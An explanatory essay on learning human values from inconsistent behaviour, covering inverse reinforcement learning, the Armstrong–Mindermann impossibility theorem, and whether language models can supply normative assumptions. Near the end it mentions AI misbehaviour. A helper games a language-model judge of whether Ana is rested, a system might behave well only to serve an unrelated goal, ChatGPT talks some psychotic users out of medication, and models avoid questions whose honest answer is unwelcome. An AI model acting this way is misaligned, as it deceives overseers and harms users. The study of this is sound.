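# Does training on human text solve the problem of learning values from inconsistent people?

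## What makes an inconsistent person hard to learn from?

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people want from evidence such as their choices, so that a machine can act for them without anyone first writing their wishes down as a formula. Most methods assume that people choose what they want, but people often misjudge things, give in to temptation, break their own plans and change their minds. When a person's actions, plans and regrets conflict, behaviour alone does not show which of them expresses the person's values. This is the demonstrator-inconsistency problem, where the demonstrator is the person whose behaviour a learning system observes. The problem is older than large language models, but they have changed the discussion because they learn from text full of people explaining and judging each other's choices.

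Suppose Ana says every morning that she will be asleep by eleven, but every night she watches videos until one and regrets it the next day. She may be making an error, expecting one more episode to end at a quarter past eleven and then losing track of time until one. She may be giving in to temptation, knowing exactly what time it is and wishing she would stop. Or she may endorse staying up because those two hours are the only ones in the day that belong to her. In that case, she would defend them if pressed, and she may express regret in the morning only because she is tired.

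All three readings predict the same promise, the same videos and the same complaint, but each calls for different help. If Ana misjudges the time, a clock in the corner of the screen may be enough. If she gives in, a clock won't help, but she might welcome an app that locks at eleven, which she could set in the morning while her resolve is good. If she values the evening, the lock is an intrusion, and it would be kindest to leave her alone or help her find free time earlier in the day.

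Sleep researchers have studied many people like Ana, who go to bed later than they intend. Nauts, Kamphorst and colleagues (2019), in *The Explanations People Give for Going to Bed Late*, interviewed 17 people who often did this and sorted their reasons into deliberate procrastination, mindless procrastination and strategic delay (waiting for a better moment to fall asleep). Suh (2026), in *Why we postpone sleep*, discusses a diary study by Kok and colleagues in which college students missed their intended bedtime on 54% of nights. The most common reason was losing track of time (32.6%), followed by wanting "me" time (20%). Suh argues that help should fit the person's reason, rather than treating every delay as failed self-control. But the researchers learned these reasons by asking, and a system given only the bedtimes would have no way to group the students by reason.

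### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technique for inferring what someone values from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. In chess the rule is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable rule for scrambling an egg or keeping someone company, so the inverse method starts with people's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the technique and its counterpart in economics, and note that both fields assume people act to maximise expected reward. The assumption can work well. In the largest published application they know of, researchers at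 Google fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns what a person values into what the person does. If $R$ is the reward function representing those values, $p$ is the planner, and $\pi$ is the resulting policy, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, then $p(R) = \pi$. The observer sees $\pi$ and wants to infer $R$ without knowing $p$.

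Most work fills in $p$ with the Boltzmann rule, under which a person picks better options more often but not always:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to choosing the best option every time. (When a choice has later consequences, $R(a)$ is replaced by the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$.) Suppose Ana watches videos on nine nights out of ten. With only two options, the rule gives $\beta\,(R_{\text{watch}} - R_{\text{sleep}}) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. An observer can recover only that product, and so cannot distinguish a mild preference that Ana follows reliably from a strong one that she follows less reliably. The reward difference is also positive for every positive $\beta$, so the Boltzmann rule can describe Ana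 only as someone who prefers videos and sometimes goes to bed early by mistake, even if she actually prefers sleep and usually fails to choose it.

The randomness in the formula may not represent mistakes. Rawat and Rust point out that economists get the same equation without any errors in it, by supposing that people respond perfectly to things the analyst can't see. On that interpretation, Ana went to bed at eleven that night because there was nothing good to watch.

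Random noise averages out, so an observer who sees enough choices will find that the person picks the preferred option most often. Systematic bias pushes choices in the same direction each time, so more observations only make the observer more confident in a wrong answer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

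Some ambiguity remains even when a demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard theorem that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's state. Roughly, one can add a bonus for entering any state and subtract it on leaving without changing the person's best course of action. This ambiguity is mild, because in that environment the same behaviour is optimal under all the candidate reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that an observer can remove ambiguities of this kind by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. They focus on the ambiguity that arises when nobody knows how rational the person is, which watching the person in more environments need not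 resolve.

### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann begin by assuming that the observer knows perfectly how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. What Ana says at breakfast is also behaviour, so $\pi$ includes her promise and her complaint along with the videos. Asking her therefore doesn't avoid the problem that follows, because relying on her answer means already assuming that her words are a better guide to her values than her evenings are.

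A planner and a reward function are compatible if together they produce the observed policy. The first theorem is that for any observed policy, every reward function has a compatible planner. The proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. That planner is compatible with every reward function, including one on which Ana cares only about the price of copper.

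Such a planner is one of several silly options. The table below reduces Ana's life to one situation, eleven o'clock, with two actions, and assumes she always watches. The top three rows show three degenerate pairs from Armstrong and Mindermann that work for any policy. The fourth row is a more sensible invented example, in which Ana values sleep more but her planner triples the appeal of whatever is on the screen ($3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, which is greater than 1). The last row negates both parts of that pair.

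| Planner | Reward for sleeping | Reward for watching | A helper maximising this reward would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "watch" whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | do anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the higher immediate reward | 0 | 1 | keep the videos coming |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lower immediate reward | 0 | −1 | get her to bed |
| Tempted: triples the reward of what is on the screen, then takes the higher | 1 | 0.4 | get her to bed |
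| Tempted, negated: flips the sign of every reward, then proceeds as the tempted planner does | −1 | −0.4 | keep the videos coming |

In every row, the planner and reward together lead Ana to watch. The negated pair is the most troublesome because it looks as detailed and psychologically rich as the sensible one but leads to the opposite recommendation. Such a pair always exists, because if the sign of the reward is flipped and the planner is built to flip it back, the behaviour doesn't change.

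How much damage could a wrong choice do? The usual measure is regret in a technical sense (not Ana's morning feeling): the reward a helper could have obtained for the person, minus what it did obtain, by the lights of the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for systems with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy $\pi$ the helper follows,

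$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

In other words, for some reward function, the helper's regret is at least half the largest regret any helper could have on any reward function. Ana's case shows where the half comes from. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper that always sends her to bed risks a regret of 2, because she might value the evening at 1 and sleep at −1. A helper that tosses a coin would average 0 in that case, so its worst-case regret is 1, and no other policy guarantees less. This worst-case figure holds only while every reward function remains possible. Any real information about what people tend to want would lower it.

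An observer can't find the right pair by preferring simple ones, as scientists do when infinitely many silly theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to showing this. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function gives back the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are at most a few instructions longer than this minimum, because they add little more than a line of code to the policy, such as "ignore the input and return this" or "give 1 for whatever this does and 0 for anything else". The negated pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the original, so a preference for simplicity can't separate a sensible account of Ana from its exact opposite.

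The proof needs a condition on the programming language, since one could design a perverse language in which the true account of Ana has the code "0" and every other account is very long. The result holds in a language where a minus sign and a search for the largest number take little code. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Requiring a simple planner, or a simple reward function, also allows them, because each pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complicated does exclude them, but it allows combinations that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

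All of that is proved. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments they describe as mostly qualitative, that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgement about Ana's biases and wishes, is much more complex than the simplest ones. They can't prove this because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and having one would more or less solve the problem. They argue first that a reasonable pair has to include a great many numbers about human bias. For example, it would have to capture how irrelevant digits from a person's social security number shift what that person will pay for goods, and apparently shift it more for chocolate than for wine. That seems true but beside the point, since the observed policy already contains those effects. Their better argument is that even someone who knows the policy still has to make many contingent choices about what counts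 as a mistake, and people don't all make the same choices. They also observe that thinkers have looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one, which they call indicative but not a proof.

The observer cannot find the right answer by preferring simplicity, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, that preference leads the observer towards the degenerate pairs. If it is false, the reasonable pair is only as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own negation, so the observer still has no grounds for choosing it.

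The same action can come from opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and judge from the odds that her hand is better. Or she may want to lose, to flatter Bob, and judge from his manner that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's face, provided the variables meant what their names suggest. A human brain can't be read this way because nobody has a list of its variables.

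The observer lacks a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as rational or as valued that can't be derived from behaviour. It favours one planner-reward pair over another that fits the behaviour equally well. An example is "People who break a promise to themselves and then regret it have usually made a mistake." Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's remark that no *ought* follows from an *is*. They also say that people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. The appeal of language models is that they might pick up those assumptions from text.

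### The standard remedies

Before language models, researchers had three main ways of supplying the missing assumption by hand.

The oldest approach is to assume that the demonstrator is nearly rational, usually by way of the Boltzmann rule. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners and the negated pair. It also implies that Ana prefers videos, based only on the count of nights. The assumption is probably fine for drivers choosing between routes they know well. People use it because it is easy to apply and roughly right over much of life, but it fails when a person's actions differ from their own plans.

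A more careful approach is to name a particular bias and build it into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this with hyperbolic discounting, a well-known model of impatience in which the value of a reward $d$ steps away is multiplied by $1/(1+kd)$. Suppose Ana values the videos at 6 and a night's sleep at 10, the benefit of sleep arrives half a day after the videos would, and $k = 1$ with half-days as steps. In the morning, the videos are one step away and the benefit of sleep is two, so she compares $6/2 = 3$ with $10/3 \approx 3.3$ and plans an early night. At eleven that night, the videos are available immediately and the benefit of sleep is one step away, so she compares 6 with $10/2 = 5$ and watches. Her preference has reversed, although the undiscounted values of the videos and sleep haven't changed. Evans and colleagues distinguish a Naive agent, who doesn't foresee the reversal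 and makes the same promise every morning, from a Sophisticated one, who foresees it and leaves the phone in the kitchen to prevent it.

Their program jointly infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases from its actions. In one test, an agent walking through a small grid of streets ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and on the café trip it took a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop. Counting visits alone would favour donuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the detour was probably an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, though the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The other experiments are more telling, because people's explanations depended on what they had been led to assume about the agent. People who had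 already seen the agent go to the café twice, and who knew that it had accurate knowledge of the neighbourhood, rated temptation as the best explanation when it ended up with a donut. People without that background more often attributed the same walk to a false belief or to a simple liking for that particular shop.

The model also contains a normative assumption. It puts the discounting in the planner and the undiscounted values, 10 against 6, in the reward function, so Ana's impatience counts as a flaw. If the discounting were in the reward function instead, she would behave the same way on the same nights, but she would be someone who cares more about this evening than about tomorrow and makes no mistake.

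Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system designed to account only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

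Researchers still take this route. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on beliefs distorted by fading memory, which would fit Ana if she lost track of time. In simulated mazes, the method inferred how forgetful an agent was from fewer than 100 steps. The researchers assumed the agent was forgetful and supplied the maze's layout and the general form of the memory process, so the method had to infer only the strength of that process.

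The remaining remedy is to learn the bias from examples instead of specifying it in advance. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for the planner, using simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes. One demonstrator was optimal, five had different biases (impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and so on), and each also had a noisy version. They then measured how much of the available reward a helper would collect for the demonstrator by pursuing the inferred reward function. The helper collected an average of 89.5% of the maximum when the network first saw 7,000 cases with the true rewards attached. It collected 86.4% when the network had no such labels but was first trained to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted from there. Assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator gave 79.7%, and assuming a perfect one gave 67.0%.

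So learning the bias beat both stock assumptions. Shah and colleagues then removed the near-optimal start, leaving the network free to find any planner and any rewards that fitted. The helper's score fell to 2.6%, or to −3.9% when they trained the two parts in alternation. Yet the version that scored 2.6% was the best at predicting behaviour. In mazes with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start, and it kept a similar lead with the biased demonstrators. The experiment illustrates the impossibility theorem, because it shows that a model can predict well what someone will do while learning almost nothing useful about what they want.

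Shah and colleagues used simulated demonstrators and networks that are now old. They found that using a network for the planner hurt performance more than learning the bias helped, at least at the time, and newer networks should have reduced that loss. Better networks won't fix the other failure, which has nothing to do with computing power. The method needed an assumption, either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that somebody knew the true rewards in some cases. Both versions also assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way from one task to the next, which Shah and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption, since people may well have different biases for different tasks. With a real person, someone also has to supply the labels. If they label a sample of Ana's nights "wanted to sleep", the network will learn a weak-willed planner, and if they label them "wanted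 the evening", it will learn a rational one.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

People may get better at pursuing what they want, though, so an observer may only need to wait. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Their example is a viewer who tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. An observer sees the choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them, and has to estimate the viewer's reward function while the viewer is still learning. How well the observer can do depends on which model of the viewer is true.

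Suppose first that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then easily find the viewer's favourite by guessing that whatever the viewer chose last is the best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's total loss under this method exceeds the viewer's by at most 1. But the observer can't learn anything beyond the favourite. Someone who picks thrillers every time may love thrillers and dislike the rest, or may like everything equally, and is a perfect no-regret learner in both cases. No method can tell these cases apart, so the total error in the estimated rewards grows at a constant rate for as long as the observer watches.

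Suppose instead that the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule, with estimates of the rewards that grow more accurate. The observer can then learn from occasional lapses, because the viewer picks a close second more often than a distant third. By counting choices and inverting the rule, the observer can recover the whole reward function (up to an added constant), with an average error that shrinks over time, as long as the viewer keeps trying every option now and then. The calculation divides by $\beta$, so the observer has to know $\beta$ beforehand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have only conjectures so far about an intermediate goal, matching the viewer's pattern of choices. They also concede that the Boltzmann rule is a poor model of human limits, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know exactly how good every option is.

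Both models assume that viewers eventually choose mostly what serves them best. If Ana is giving in to temptation, she never does. Her thousandth night is like her first, so she is not a no-regret learner, and what she chooses most often isn't what she values most. Using either method, we would still conclude that Ana wants videos.

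## How could human text supply what behaviour leaves out?

A friend who hears about one of Ana's bad weeks will usually conclude that she should charge her phone in the kitchen, or that she should stop feeling guilty about the only free time she gets. The friend has seen far less of her behaviour than an observer who records every night, but has normative assumptions about what tiredness, promises and regret tend to mean. People also write these assumptions down, and language models learn from that writing in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of it.

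Stuart Armstrong, who proved the impossibility theorem with Mindermann, thinks machines can get the missing assumptions this way. He makes the case in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, building on two earlier posts. It comes to four premises:

1. People judge one another's errors, temptations and motives all the time, and they often agree.
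2. They write these judgements down, as regret, advice, excuses and gossip.
3. Predicting such text well requires a model of the judgements behind it.
4. Anyone can then elicit the judgements, by describing what a person did and asking the model what the person wanted.

If all four hold, a system that learns values can ask a language model for something it could never get by watching.

### Judging other people

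Armstrong supports the claim about agreement with examples that hardly anyone would dispute. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. People reach these conclusions without examining anyone's brain. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution reused much the same mental machinery for judging others as for judging oneself. One person's account of Ana therefore tends to match another's, and often matches her own. The match is imperfect and varies between individuals and cultures.

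These judgements follow a pattern that Armstrong describes in *Normative assumptions*. He starts with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and which almost everyone calls a bias. Suppose instead that the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers offer more. That looks less like a mistake. If the seller also tells the buyers that the exchange will be broadcast, offering less after an insult looks perfectly reasonable. In all three cases something other than the product changes the price, but people treat the random number as irrelevant to what anyone cares about, and pride and reputation as relevant. Armstrong concludes that rationality is mostly a theory about what shouldn't matter. It isn't illogical to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because everybody accepts that the time of day matters to appetite.

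A commenter on that post made the same point about money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave a person with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. Economists treat them as proof of irrationality, but a person who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment. Calling the trades a mistake requires knowing what sort of thing people care about, and the trades don't contain that information.

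Predicting text can teach a model how people judge cases like Ana's, because knowing this improves its predictions. Suppose an advice columnist gets letters from many people like Ana, and tells half of them to lock the phone away and the other half to enjoy their evenings. Training penalises a model by $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. A model that can't tell the letters apart gives each reply a probability of ½, so its penalty is 1 bit per letter. If a model has learned what the columnist looks for, and its 90% confident predictions are right nine times out of ten, its average penalty is about 0.47 bits. Over billions of passages, training favours the model that has learned the columnist's judgement. Prediction may not strictly require that judgement, because a model might get most of the benefit from a shortcut, such as noticing which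 letters contain the word "guilty".

### Kasparov and his daughter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped found inverse reinforcement learning, objected to the theorem with what became the best-known example in this discussion, a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. The theorem allows for the explanation that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Russell thought this explanation was ridiculous and doubted that the theorem mattered much in practice.

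Armstrong agrees that it's ridiculous in that case. But he has tried to lose to his young daughter at chess without making it too obvious, and has sometimes won by accident because she couldn't see the trick he had left for her. The setting distinguishes those games from Kasparov's, and an observer has to know what the setting means. Real dollars and Monopoly dollars are both coloured paper, and nothing in the paper shows that people care about one and not the other.

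Armstrong then tried the example on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He described Kasparov playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and making a weak queen move, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and mentioned the money and the prestige. Armstrong then kept the weak move but replaced the computer with a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage. GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be certain, but that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning. In another case, about someone who shouts insults, it answered that the person probably didn't wish to help. When asked for an exception, it suggested that the shouting might be meant to make people aware of a mistake.

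This test used a handful of prompts on a model that is now very old, with no comparison against people's answers. The prompt about the daughter also made the task easier by stating that Kasparov was trying to encourage her. The model had to connect that aim to a chess move but didn't have to discover the aim itself. A commenter found that the original GPT-3 gave erratic answers to these prompts, while a version tuned on human feedback gave sensible ones. Armstrong claimed only that the model had some judgement and that later models would have more.

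### Ana's evenings in numbers

Bayes' rule shows what text adds and where it enters. The probability of a reading of Ana, after seeing some evidence, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that evidence if the reading is true. All three readings (error, temptation and endorsement) predict her promises, videos and complaints equally well. If each gives that behaviour the same probability $c$, then for any reading $r$,

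$$P(r \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{c\,P(r)}{c\,P(\text{error}) + c\,P(\text{temptation}) + c\,P(\text{endorsement})} = P(r)$$

The $c$ cancels, and the three priors add up to 1, so the posterior equals the prior. An observer who starts with a probability of one third on each reading ends with the same probabilities. More nights of the same kind don't help, because their likelihoods cancel too.

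Now suppose the observer takes a prior from a language model trained on many accounts of people who stay up late. The prior is 0.20 for error, 0.65 for temptation and 0.15 for endorsement. (These numbers are invented.) Ana then tells a friend that she wishes she could stop staying up late, a remark the observer hasn't heard before. Based on how people talk, the model estimates that the probability of this remark is 0.5 if she is making an error, 0.8 if she is giving in to temptation and 0.2 if she endorses staying up late.

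| Reading | Prior from text | Probability of the remark | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Temptation | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Endorsement | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.65, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The observer is now 80% confident that Ana is giving in to temptation and has good reason to offer her the app that locks at eleven.

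The numbers that broke the tie, both the prior and the probabilities attached to the remark, all came from assumptions. The observer heard Ana's words but assumed that tempted people say such things four times as often as contented ones. A listener who thought that everyone says them out of politeness would use 0.8 for all three readings and learn nothing from the remark. The conclusion depends just as much on the prior. If the text had led the model to put 0.65 on endorsement and 0.15 on temptation, the same remark would leave endorsement slightly ahead, at 0.37 against 0.34, and the observer would have no good case for the lock.

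Considering only three readings was another assumption, made before the arithmetic started. Leaving out the reading that Ana cares only about the price of copper amounts to giving it a prior of zero. Nobody who writes about tired people mentions copper, so a model trained on their writing would leave that reading out too. Excluding such readings may be the most valuable thing that text provides.

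### Whether this refutes the theorem

Armstrong is explicit that the theorem still stands, and that language models supply the premise it showed to be missing.

Text can't supply quite all of it, because writing is behaviour too. A model that predicted every advice column perfectly would have learned the columnists' policy, and by the theorem that policy is compatible with any reward function, including one on which columnists want their readers to be miserable. Somebody has to decide that people's opinions are evidence before we can infer that Ana gave in to temptation from the fact that people would say she did. Armstrong states this as a separate assumption, that one human's picture of another's preferences and rationality carries information about them. Most of us would grant that, but it isn't in the text, and anyone who uses a model this way has adopted it. Given that assumption, the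 text can break the tie between reward functions without anyone writing out the thousands of detailed judgements by hand.

Before he turned to language models, Armstrong had already worried about how far to trust the opinions. In *Normative assumptions* he considers asking people what they value and then training a system to discount their lies and biases. But someone has to label the lies, and the labels are human statements too, so they raise the same problem. He thought a machine-learned digest of human statements about values would be far from useless as a definition of them, but would probably have "hideous edge case failures". He preferred that researchers first identify the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, teach a system to recognise those, and only then apply it to what people say. Even so, he expected people to keep disagreeing about how to resolve the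 inconsistencies, because human values are underdefined.

### Gaps in the text

One commenter on Armstrong's language-model post doubted that much text of the right kind exists. Sentences such as "she did this, so she must have wanted that" are rare, and those that do exist are incomplete, because people find their goals hard to put into words. Descriptions of behaviour are much more common, so the commenter suggested asking the model what a person with a given goal would do, then working backwards from behaviour to the goals that best explain it.

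This is Bayes' rule again, and it uses the more plentiful kind of text. It also brings in unstated normative assumptions, because the model shares the human idea that "a person who wants to sleep" sometimes gives in but never sets out to do the opposite of what she wants. But working backwards from Ana's behaviour still returns all three readings, so it doesn't break the tie. The commenter saw that several goals might fit and hoped that more varied behaviour would separate them. Sometimes it will, as when Ana buys a timed lock for her phone, but the purchase helps only an observer who already assumes that people buy locks to resist temptation. I think the complaint about scarcity is weaker than the one about incompleteness. Novels, diaries and letters are full of motives that no one states as a rule, but someone like Ana may never have found words for what she gets from her evenings.

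Armstrong himself raised the problem of grounding. A system might handle the phrase "ensure human flourishing" perfectly in text while meaning something else by "human" or "flourishing". Another commenter didn't see this as an obstacle, because language already carries a good map of the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles", for example, because dogs are mammals. A reply in the thread was that a correct map isn't enough once a system pursues a goal stated in words, because the goal is easier to reach if the words can shift in meaning. Suppose a helper must make Ana well rested, and a language model decides from her phone records whether she is. The helper could satisfy the model by turning off the screen at eleven but leaving the sound on, which would keep Ana awake. The commenter replied that this can happen only if the helper controls the model that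 interprets the words, but the helper in this example misleads the model without controlling it. So capable models probably have little trouble knowing what "rested" means, but their answers become unreliable when something else optimises against them.

The concepts also have to extend to cases that nobody has written about. If a drug removed the need for sleep, Ana might still want early nights, or it might turn out that she had only wanted not to be tired. Text about tired people doesn't directly show which is true. The more optimistic commenter expected concepts that mark natural divisions in the world to extend well, but conceded that "flourishing" means different things to different people.

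One commenter replied that the missing information need not be normative. They argued that because natural selection produced human beings, people's rewards should correlate with reproductive success and their decision-making should be efficient for the environment they evolved in. This narrows the possible explanations of people's behaviour, but it relies on an assumption about how values relate to fitness. An observer who applied that assumption even somewhat strictly would count contraception as a mistake.

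### Representing, reporting and acting

If the text does contain the assumptions, a language model might do any of three things with them. It might represent them somewhere in its internal workings, report them when asked, or act on them, so that the judgement it would report decides what it does when it has a choice to make on Ana's behalf. Armstrong's prompts tested reporting. If the answers are good enough, they are also evidence that the model represents the assumptions, but not that it acts on them.

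The best-known argument over how understanding human values relates to caring about them began in 2023, when the researcher Matthew Barnett criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Barnett wrote about the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person would. He argued that GPT-4 was close to doing this, because anyone could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good and get a sensible answer in plain words. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer. He said the institute had treated value identification as a serious difficulty in its own right, separate from getting a machine to care, though he didn't accuse the three of having predicted that machines would never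 understand people. He quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought that if one of two hard problems had turned out easier than expected, they should be more optimistic.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He had always been talking about getting something into a system's preferences, which is different from getting it into the system's predictions. In 2024 he added a similar note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an old essay about a device that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. He wrote that the essay's point was how much information human values contain, which matters because all of it has to get into a machine's preferences. The amount makes the problem worse because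 nobody has a reliable way of putting anything there. Soares likewise recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care.

A commenter summed up Barnett's side, in a form he accepted, as saying that little information now has to be transferred, because a program can contain a line that calls GPT and asks it what's good. The institute's side answered that a line that phones a random stranger and asks is just as short and doesn't solve the problem. Barnett's sympathisers thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing of the context, while a language model could run inside the system and follow every step of its reasoning.

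They also disagreed about what training can reach. A defender of the institute's view argued that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences, since a system indifferent to human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics. A critic replied that developers choose what to penalise in training, and can penalise bad behaviour as readily as bad predictions. The defender answered that a system with some unrelated goal would earn the same rewards as one that meant well, if it worked out that good behaviour served its goal. But Bensinger conceded that the institute should have said more, earlier, about how hard it is to make a system adopt the goal its designers chose.

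The dispute is partly about who predicted what, and it comes partly from two uses of "human values", which can mean what people say when asked or what they would conclude after long and careful thought. On the problem of inconsistent demonstrators, Barnett seems right to me about what matters most, which is that a source of normative assumptions that anyone can question in plain language is much better than none. His opponents are right that good answers don't prove good conduct, as Barnett himself said.

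Yudkowsky and Soares have since put their view more bluntly in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they accept that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but add that "this doesn't help much", because using a word easily doesn't make a model steer towards what the word describes. In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, they say that ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, but talks some of them out of it. This example describes particular failures and doesn't show how common they are.

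### What models say and what they do

Several groups have tried to measure the gap between the values a model states and the actions it chooses. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and then had them choose between an action that fitted the value and one that went against it. The most consistent model, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the least consistent scored 0.18. However, GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in only 15% of cases. Its score is lower than this would suggest because the measure appears to leave out the many cases in which the model agreed with the value both times. The models also only picked descriptions of actions in a multiple-choice question and did not carry them out.

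People aren't very consistent on such tests either. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated only weakly (0.32) with their choices in everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 human participants. A model trained on human text may have learned this inconsistency, or the questionnaire may be a poor predictor of anyone's choices.

The measured match between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models ranked highest in the abstract with the values they favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings for one large Llama model correlated at about 0.2. When they could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, that correlation rose to about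 0.7, because the ranking no longer included preferences that the model barely had. But when they could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero for many models, because they no longer picked a side often enough to produce a usable ranking. So part of the reported gap comes from forcing an answer where there was no settled preference. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas, which often made the match worse.

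Other experiments come closer to real choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out whichever they picked. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. The models also avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgement. Ana's question about whether she is wasting her evenings falls into both categories, so a model that correctly judges that she is giving in to temptation may still prefer to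 answer a different question.

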